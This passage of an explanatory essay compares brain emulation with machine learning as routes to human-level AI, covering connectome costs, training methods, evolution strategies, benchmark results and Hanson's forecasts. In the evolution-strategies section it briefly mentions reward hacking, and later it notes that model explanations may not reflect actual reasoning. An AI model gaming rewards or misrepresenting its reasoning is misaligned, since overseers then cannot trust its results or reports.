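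No government could afford to proofread a human connectome at Wellcome's prices. At one dollar per neuron, it would be extremely expensive but possible. The human figures may be too low, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume. If the cost scales with volume, each human neuron would cost about twice as much as a mouse neuron.

### Which new methods have reduced the cost?

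Better software has made the biggest difference so far. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron but at least 40 hours for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. At 40 hours each, proofreading a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, a year's work for 1.4 million people.

In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces this work about 80-fold. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to learn what real neurons look like. When two fragments might belong to the same cell, the network scores how plausible their combined shape is. If joining them would produce a neuron with two cell bodies, for example, the program can reject the match without asking a person.

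An 80-fold reduction would cut the proofreading for a mouse brain to about 17,500 working years, and Wellcome's cost estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take only 3,700 working years. By the same two calculations, a human brain would still take between 10 and 20 million working years.

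Expansion microscopy, which makes tissue swell before imaging, could make scanning cheaper as well. Researchers have used it to resolve details of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, fine enough to trace all the neurons in a sample. Other researchers have used it to image entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than an electron microscope could, but at lower resolution. Mapping a mouse connectome requires both that speed and the finer resolution.

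Protein barcodes, which let software match separated pieces of the same neuron, could remove much of the remaining proofreading. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing them and hopes they will make whole mouse connectomes feasible in the coming years. So far it has demonstrated the principle only on small samples.

Connectome-seq, which uses a different kind of barcode, might avoid tracing altogether. Each neuron makes its own RNA barcode, and specialised proteins carry copies of it to the synapses. Researchers separate out the synapses and sequence the RNA. If barcodes A and B turn up in the same synapse, neurons A and B are connected. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* reports that the method mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse and found previously unknown connections between cell types. Those neurons are only one in 70,000 of the mouse's total, and a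 list of connected pairs does not show the cells' shapes.

### Which step is slowest?

Proofreading has been the slowest step in brain mapping, but finding out what the neurons do is an even slower part of emulation. No method has recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, including the worm's.

In the 1980s, researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements per second. They can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. That is 700 times the current rate for a mouse and 860,000 times the current rate for a human.

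The increase from 1,000 to 20 million over 40 years is about 12-fold per decade. If that rate continued, recording would reach the level required for a mouse in about 26 years and for a human in about 55. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a slower rate, roughly fivefold per decade, at which recording would reach those levels in 41 and 85 years.

Even those dates are probably optimistic, because the trend may run into physical limits. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and microscopes cannot see deep into a large brain without surgery. Scanning a dead brain avoids these limits, because technicians can cut the brain up and take as long as they need.

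For larger brains, progress therefore depends on inferring function from structure, an approach that Schons calls speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". If this approach fails, a mouse connectome would not be enough to emulate a mouse, even if the connectome cost nothing to produce.

AI could help with some of this, as PATHFINDER already has. But Schons doubts that it will speed up every step, because much of the work is handling living animals and brain tissue, and better software does not make chemicals soak into tissue faster.

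### When might the next milestones arrive?

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or young zebrafish, could arrive between 2029 and 2034. The Allen Institute reports the same range. Preserving Hope, by contrast, says much of the fly research community thought uploading a fly was probably decades away.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as uploading a fly. Preserving Hope requires an uploaded fly to do everything the original could, indefinitely and in unfamiliar situations. A model could pass a demanding set of laboratory tests years before it met that standard. But three years looks very short even for passing such tests, given that the best untrained models of the fly still cannot stand up.

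Estimates for a complete mouse connectome also differ. Schons describes a way to produce one in about five years for 100 million dollars, although he later estimates that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years, which would mean the late 2030s or about 2040. The National Institutes of Health programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete map ready by 2033. The later dates seem more realistic, because Schons's schedule depends on applying new methods to a volume about 500 times larger than the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail so far.

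Emulating a mouse brain would take longer than mapping it. Schons suggests it could happen in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, but he allows that it could take ten more years and cost ten times as much. His estimate also depends on first succeeding with a smaller brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly 0.5 billion dollars a year over the past 20 years, divided among many small academic grants. Emulating a fly-sized brain would cost a few hundred million dollars, or most of a year's funding. Emulating a mouse brain would take two years' funding at Schons's central cost estimate.

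## How did AI reach its present level, and was that evolution?

Companies built the most capable AI systems of late 2026, known as frontier models, by training neural networks in two stages, not by scanning brains or making programs compete to survive.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict text that people wrote. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. Its error is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce this error. If the probability rises to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.4. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires considerable knowledge and some reasoning.

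The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. *ESSAM* (2026), a paper on an alternative method, calls this a key step in training the leading language models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

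### Why did this outpace blind evolution?

A fitness score is a single number for a whole program. It shows that one copy did better than another, but not which of their differences mattered. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in a neural network, works backwards from the error through each layer to find a derivative for every weight. This backward pass takes about twice as much computing as running the network once.

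Suppose a network has a billion weights and one run takes a hundredth of a second. To find the same derivatives by trial, a computer would have to change one weight, run the network, restore the weight and repeat this for every other weight, which would take 116 days. With a backward pass, finding them all takes about 0.03 seconds.

Evolution also changes many weights at once, but it makes the changes at random and keeps those that help. If a network has *d* weights, a small random step typically changes the error only about 1/√*d* as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half of all random steps increase the error. With a billion weights, 1/√*d* is about 1/32,000. Trying a thousand random steps and keeping the best raises this to about 1/10,000. In this example, evolution therefore uses 1,000 runs to make a ten-thousandth of the progress that gradient descent makes with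 the computation of three runs, so it is about three million times less efficient.

The billion derivatives all come from the same prediction error, so they are not a billion separate facts. They are useful because they show how to change each weight in response to that error. Text also provides constant feedback. A thousand-word article gives the network about a thousand errors to learn from, while a trading program might receive only one bank balance a month.

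Gradients help less in reinforcement learning, because a model may write thousands of words before it receives one score. The backward pass can still compute how each weight affected the words the model wrote, but not which of those words were responsible for the score.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Many researchers believed that evolutionary methods could not work on networks this large. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, challenged this by using one to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, which means training them further for particular tasks. An evolution strategy repeats four steps:

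1. Make many copies of the model and add small random changes to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Convert each score into a number that shows how far it is above or below the average.
4. Multiply each copy's changes by this number, average the results, and add a fraction of that average to the original model.

For example, suppose there are two copies. One has 0.02 added to a certain weight and scores 60. The other has 0.02 subtracted from that weight and scores 50. The converted scores are +1 and −1, so both results contribute to raising the weight.

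Qiu and colleagues report that their method handled delayed rewards better than established forms of reinforcement learning, trained more stably and produced less "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

Averaging is part of the reason this works with billions of weights. In the earlier example, the weighted average of a thousand random changes makes about a thousandth as much progress as a gradient step, which is ten times as much as keeping only the best copy. But the main reason is probably that gradient descent had already trained these models. For a new task, relatively few combinations of weights may matter, so random errors in the rest would do little harm and the search could take much longer steps than the example assumes.

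*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, an evolution strategy that needs less computation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs a random number for each. EGGROLL can produce all the changes by multiplying two lists of 4,096 random numbers, so it needs only 8,192. Kaya and Hashemi calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that, under simplifying assumptions, this shortcut increases the random variation in the result by only 0.098% for a layer of this size. They also developed a variant that needs one test per random change instead of two. Given the same running time, the variant did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none.

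Evolution strategies can also be used for goals that don't suit ordinary training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one to train models to judge their own knowledge. Each model is scored on how its answer to a question relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, whereas gradient descent normally learns from individual examples. Evolution needs only a score, so it can also improve systems that include ordinary program code, which has no derivatives.

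These results are good evidence that evolutionary methods can handle large models. They give only modest support to the tool version of the claim, because most of the models had gained nearly all their abilities through gradient descent before the evolution strategy began. They do not support the strict version, because engineers choose the tasks and the scores, and no copy survives to have descendants of its own. Kaya and Hashemi also show that EGGROLL's average update is closely related to the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, so the method is more like noisy gradient estimation than natural selection.

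### Copying what people wrote

The original dispute was about whether copying brains would work sooner than designing or evolving intelligence by other means. Neither side paid much attention to a third possibility, copying what brains had produced. A language model can explain photosynthesis because thousands of people have explained it in writing, not because earlier models were selected for understanding plants.

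Training needs far less computing than rerunning evolution would, probably in large part because it starts from human writing. The largest known training run in September 2025 used about 200 trillion times less computing than Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of what such a rerun would take. Evolution contributed indirectly by producing the people who wrote the text, but that isn't evidence that competing programs could do the same.

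A model trained this way is not a whole-brain emulation, because it does not copy any one person's brain. If it reaches human level before an emulation does, the claim that AI would come first will be true.

Human writing does not firmly limit what these models can do, because reinforcement learning can reward solutions nobody has written down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

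### How capable is AI in late 2026?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

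METR published new results in November 2026 after adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

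The models did worse at tasks that require judgment. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time horizon had critics well before this update. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of people. He also pointed out that its tasks were unrealistic, since a computer could score all of them and few involved scarce resources or penalties for mistakes.

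ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of simple puzzle games, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The score for each level is

(actions the human needed / actions the model needed)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where "the human" is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as this person scores 25%. A total of 63% therefore doesn't have to mean that the model failed a third of the games. It could have solved every level with about 26% more actions than the human.

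In March 2026, every frontier model tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with a different one. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. People remember their own reasoning too, so the higher score isn't obviously unfair.

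Training on similar puzzles may also raise scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Fable models scored about 20%. But Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 on a private test of similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although nobody has shown that it did.

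The best evidence of how well AI does real work comes from OpenAI's own researchers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. Part of the improvement may have occurred because researchers changed which tasks they delegate.

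An agent that needs a person to check and repair half of its work is much less useful than one that usually succeeds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, therefore estimated how long a real task could be if agents had to succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The rest suggests that well-defined tests make AI look considerably better at ordinary work than it is.

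### Is that human-level?

No test covers a fair sample of all mental work. METR's tasks come mostly from software and AI research, ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, and OpenAI's figures describe one unusual workplace.

Someone who believes that human-level AI already exists could argue that the tests require more than ordinary human ability. Most people could not design a useful test of AI for METR or do four hours of research at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) also describes an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The result is striking, but the researchers polled had helped to build the newest model.

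The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the opposite view in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's chart shows nothing about general intelligence. He doubts, for example, that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Failures also compound over a long project. A model that completes each task with probability 0.5 will finish about 3% of projects that require five tasks in a row, unless somebody corrects its failures.

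According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work but reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from many occupations.

Marcus has the better case if human-level AI means doing nearly all mental work, because agents still fail at much of the everyday work of the people who build them. Under a lower standard, such as matching an ordinary person at most short tasks, current models may already qualify.

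### Was any of this progress evolutionary?

Even if human-level AI has arrived or soon will, that would establish only the order claim. The other versions depend on how the ability arose. Three features of AI development resemble evolution to some extent:

| Process | What varies | What the next version inherits | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies compete for customers | Models, prices and features | The company's methods, data and code, and sometimes weights | Customers and investors |
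| Laboratories try many variants | Network designs, training methods and settings | The best design so far | Researchers, using test scores |
| AI systems help with AI research | Code and experiments, many of them written by models | Better training methods and tools | Researchers, who decide which results to use |

### Competition for customers

A company runs more copies of a model when customer demand rises, much as profitable programs would multiply in a direct market. But the copies are identical, the company keeps the profits, and its engineers create the next model. If the engineers left, customers could still choose the best existing model, but they would never get a better one.

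Competition mainly contributes money. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing about eightfold a year. Companies spend much of this revenue on computing, which helps them train better models and attract more customers.

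Spending on AI is far larger than spending on brain research. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made more than $200 billion of capital investments, much of it in data centres for AI. That is over 400 times the roughly $0.5 billion spent worldwide each year on basic neuroscience. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, or about $600,000 in a working year. At that rate, agents for about 830 researchers would cost as much as all the world's basic neuroscience.

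Competition of this kind supports the order claim, since it helps explain why AI not copied from a brain has advanced so quickly. It doesn't support the strict version, because the competitors are companies with engineers rather than the agents themselves.

### Trying many variants

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how trial and error improves AI training. Volunteers compete to train the same small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements. Together these made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

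This process has variation, inheritance and selection, with measured time as the fitness function. But the contributors usually have a reason to expect that a change will help. If every such process counted as evolution, so would most engineering, including the development of aeroplanes, and the tool version would be almost trivially true.

A more useful rule is to count a search as evolution only if a computer creates, scores and selects the variants, as in AlphaEvolve and evolution strategies. By that rule, the tool version has some support, because engineers use such searches to improve AI. But the tool version also needs evidence that these searches produced a substantial share of what frontier models can do, and no published account of how these models are trained appears to show that.

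### AI systems doing AI research

AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae reported that each OpenAI researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. More hours of work don't necessarily mean more progress, since agents can spend them on failed experiments.

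The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusions. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In that case, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

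This estimate warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of a general capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024.

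The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be right, because companies spend on staff, data and experiments as well as training compute.

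Employees' estimates do little to settle the matter. Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important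 contributions to training on its own.

For now, AI research by AI supports the order claim, because it speeds up a route that does not copy brains. It supports the tool version only where the agents run evolutionary searches. A researcher who starts 16 agents and uses the best result is selecting among results, but the agent that produced the best one leaves no more descendants than the others.

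If an AI system designed a better successor, tested it and handed over the work, all without human help, that would be self-improvement, but the successor's ability would still come from design rather than evolution. For the strict version to hold, competition among many such systems would have to produce gains that one working alone could not.

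## Why did some expect emulation first, and have their reasons held up?

Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for expecting emulation before other kinds of human-level AI. He argued that people could copy a brain without understanding it, that AI was advancing very slowly, and that a mind has too many parts for anyone to reinvent them all. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book about a world of emulations, he presented this future as plausible enough to study but did not claim it was certain.

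### Does copying avoid the need to understand?

In his 1994 *Extropy* article, Hanson suggested that computers might match the brain's processing power well before programmers knew how to give them human-level intelligence. Anyone who could copy a brain then would have a machine to run it on and no designed AI to compete with. In his later talk, he compared the models of brain cells to an emulator, a program that lets old software run unchanged on a new computer. He argued that good enough models should exist, because physical effects are local and brains keep working despite small disturbances, but he allowed that the models might be hard to find.

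Tyler thought it was misleading to compare brain emulation with moving ordinary software to a new computer. In the ordinary case, most of the complexity is in the software. If most of it were in the emulator, programmers wouldn't bother to write one. For example, a payroll program might have a million lines but run on an old computer with only 60 kinds of instruction. A programmer could emulate that computer by using the manufacturer's manual to write and test 60 short routines, without reading the payroll program. Tyler argued that a brain's large-scale structure mostly organises itself as small parts react to one another and to the environment. On this view, much of the complexity is in the small parts, which the emulator has to reproduce.

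If complexity means the amount of information, Tyler is probably wrong. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Identifying one of its 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so recording which neuron each synapse leads to takes nearly 800 terabytes. The human genome, which guides the growth of every neuron, has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or less than one gigabyte. Most of the information is therefore in the wiring, which a scan could copy without anyone understanding it.

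But a short set of rules can be very hard to discover. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring for 40 years and still can't use it to emulate the worm, largely because they don't know enough about how its 300 neurons behave. Hanson was right that emulation needs no theory of intelligence, but the difficulty with the worm suggests Tyler was right about where the hard work would be.

A bigger problem for Hanson's argument is that he was comparing emulation with AI that people would design from scratch, and engineers have since found that they can skip much of the understanding too. They write a procedure for gradient descent, and the network gets its abilities from data. A commenter on *How Good 99% Brains?* made this objection, saying that the real alternative to writing AI by hand was to feed lots of data to a well-chosen learning algorithm. The commenter expected this to succeed sooner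 than emulation, and so far that forecast looks much better than Hanson's.

An emulation would still have the advantage of starting with an adult's education. Tyler doubted this would matter much. He thought training took a long time only for robots that had to practise in the physical world, and that a system could learn much faster from data on the internet. Companies later trained language models in much this way.

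### Was AI really centuries away?

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written after a conference in 2012, he considered how far the field had come in about 20 years. The most impressive demonstration he saw at the conference was a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences as true and only 8% as describing an important event in the video.

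Hanson guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without speeding up. A few other people at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed. He put the same question to researchers he met over the next five years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), from a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists their answers, including these:

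| Field | Researcher | Distance covered in 20 years | Was progress speeding up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | No |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | No |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | No answer listed |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | No answer listed |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | Yes |
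| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | No, slowing down |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Yes |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | No answer listed |

Hanson estimated that AI would take two to four centuries, because a field that covers 5% of the distance every 20 years needs 400 years in total, and one that covers 10% needs 200. He expected emulation to take roughly a century even if it required a very detailed model of the brain, so on these figures emulation would easily come first.

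The calculation assumes that progress never speeds up. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in its first 20 years, with its speed doubling every ten years. It would cover the other 95% in about 39 more years, whereas Hanson's method gives 380. Some of the researchers he surveyed reported acceleration. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, 44% of those who answered that question said progress was speeding up. In a larger survey in 2016, 67% said so.

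AI Impacts also applied Hanson's method to the answers from the 2016 survey, with very different results:

| Whose answers | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Researchers Hanson asked | 372 |
| 2016 survey, people with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 |

Experience explains part of the difference, because Hanson sought out people with long careers. They may have a better sense of how slowly research usually goes, but they may also have spent their careers on methods that were going out of date.

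The blogger Peter McCluskey raised a similar possibility in *AGI Timelines* (2016). Hanson had relied on the median answer from his experts, which makes sense if human-level AI needs separate successes in many fields. But some fields are guesses about which method will work, and if one method succeeds, it can make the others obsolete, so the pace of a typical field hardly matters. McCluskey's example was genetic algorithms, which already looked fairly obsolete compared with neural networks. He also noted that Hanson's experts disagreed about whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

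Hanson had good reason to ask about fields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, because it is easy in hindsight to pick out the areas that happened to do well. McCluskey accepted that forecasters often neglect this kind of outside evidence, but thought they should combine it with other approaches. He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when AI other than emulation would arrive, given Hanson's assumptions about emulations.

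Progress since then has mostly been faster than the extrapolation predicted. At Kautz's rate, language would have taken 180 years from 2016. Within ten years, people were routinely using language models to write reports, translate documents and answer detailed questions. At Husfeldt's rate, explanations that people can understand would have been about 4,000 years away. Language models now write them all the time, though they don't always describe how the model actually reached its answer.

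Mitchell's field includes letter puzzles such as "if *a* becomes *ab*, what does *z* become?" In an informal test in the early 2020s, an OpenAI language model solved nine out of ten. It missed this one, answering *zb* when the intended answer was probably *zy*. Ten puzzles are too few to prove much, but the result doesn't suggest progress of only 5% every 20 years. Work on video has also advanced. The video system that impressed Hanson in 2012 wrote true sentences about a quarter of the time, whereas Gary Marcus recently doubted whether a model could sensibly discuss a new two-hour film.

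Robotics may turn out to be closer to what Hanson's researchers described. That would matter less here, because the comparison is about mental work.

Hanson also measured progress by income. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he pointed out that the world economy pays human workers far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. AI's share had been rising very slowly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ege Erdil said that people who extrapolate this kind of trend, as Hanson likes to do, will conclude that full automation is centuries away. But if AI earned 0.1% of the world's income and its share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about ten years. Growth would presumably slow before then, but a tiny share today is compatible with very different dates for full automation.

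### How many parts does a mind have?

Hanson's third reason depends on the difference between measuring a program by its lines of code and measuring it by the computing it uses. Suppose a weather program has a million lines, and the 5,000 that calculate air flow take 90% of the processor time. Someone who understood only those 5,000 lines would understand 90% of the program by computing use but 0.5% by code.

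*How Good 99% Brains?* argued that the volume of a brain region is more like computing use than like lines of code. The regions that are easiest to understand probably contain the least "code", so understanding the easiest quarter of the brain's volume might mean understanding 1% or less of its code. Even people who understood 99% of the volume could be far from building anything as useful as a whole brain.

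A simple model shows why the number of parts matters. Suppose a mind needs *n* separate parts, and people have a 90% chance of working out each one by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that they work out every part by then is 0.9^*n*, which is 35% for 10 parts but only 0.003% for 100. An emulation copies all the parts at once, so people don't have to work out each one.

Hanson thought that people who expected AI first were hoping for a concise, powerful theory of intelligence. He replied that "content matters more than architecture", and language models have partly proved him right. Their designs are simple compared with the content they store, which takes many billions of weights. But programmers didn't have to work out that content piece by piece. The models learned grammar, geography and programming through one training procedure, from the same collection of text.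 The chances of success in different areas were therefore far from independent, so the 0.9^*n* calculation is much too pessimistic.

The unevenness of current AI fits Hanson's view. OpenAI's agents, for example, were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the software that runs finished models. If present training methods can't produce a few of the necessary abilities, AI could remain below human level for a long time. But one general method has already produced far more of those abilities than his argument would suggest.

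### Would work on one route speed up the other?

Bostrom thought that work on emulation would lead to neuromorphic AI before emulation itself, which conflicts with Hanson's argument. Hanson accepted that engineers who could almost emulate a brain would have much better data about its parts. But he argued that the more parts there are, the less likely anyone is to understand them all before emulation becomes possible.

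A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described emulation as a way of stealing a technology instead of designing it. In the commenter's analogy, an advanced civilisation keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People could get better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then gain all of it when they opened the lock.

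So far, partial maps of brains have done little to advance AI. The fly connectome has taught biologists a lot about flies, but it plays no obvious part in the most capable AI systems. Brain research did inspire artificial neural networks, but that was decades before anyone had mapped a complete nervous system. Bostrom's scenario could still happen, though AI has advanced without it.

If emulation had come first, other AI might have followed quickly. Hanson said in his talk that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years but could double every month once emulations do the work. If other AI were 300 years away at the present rate, it would take 20 doublings, or 20 months in an economy of emulations. This assumes AI research keeps pace with the economy. Hanson expected it to fall behind, partly because computer hardware was improving more slowly. McCluskey expected AI research to speed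 up, because emulated researchers would be more intelligent, might run faster than people and could learn from experiments on emulations. He thought the gain in intelligence alone could more than double the pace.

The more relevant possibility now is that capable AI arrives first and then speeds up emulation. Suppose an AI that was better than any human researcher appeared tomorrow. It could take over the proofreading of brain maps and the design of experiments, but several slow physical steps would remain:

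1. **Learning how neurons change.** To find out how neurons change over hours and days, the AI would probably need experiments on neurons grown in the laboratory, which take one to three months to mature. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many it would take. Simulating molecules could replace some of the experiments if the methods became much cheaper.
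2. **Testing on a mouse.** Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers would want to emulate at least one mouse first, to check that the scan collected everything they needed. This could easily take several months.
3. **Scanning a person.** A human brain would make about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each needs four or five days of chemical treatment and imaging, including about 1.5 hours of handling. The handling adds up to 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. Finishing the scan in a year would also take about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1 billion to $2 billion.

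Altogether, the work might take six months if everything succeeded on the first attempt and somebody spent around $10 billion to do as much as possible in parallel. More than a year seems more realistic. Even that estimate assumes an AI far better than people at research, and microscopes that combine the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another. An AI only about as good as a human researcher would help less.

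It is also unclear who would pay for an emulation. Running one at normal speed might take about 20,000 high-end AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour, 200 times the cost of a senior professional at $200 an hour. If the emulation could run five times faster on the same chips, an hour's work would still cost 40 times as much as the professional's.

This would remove the commercial motive in Hanson's 1994 scenario. He expected investors to pay for uploads because, "without A.I.", uploads would be productive workers. AI could make emulation much easier technically, but if cheaper AI can already do the work, investors have little reason to fund uploads. Tyler predicted that few people would still be interested in emulation once other intelligent machines existed. Some might want it for other reasons, such as survival after death or, as Schons suggests, scientific and medical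 research.

### What do the forecasts say?

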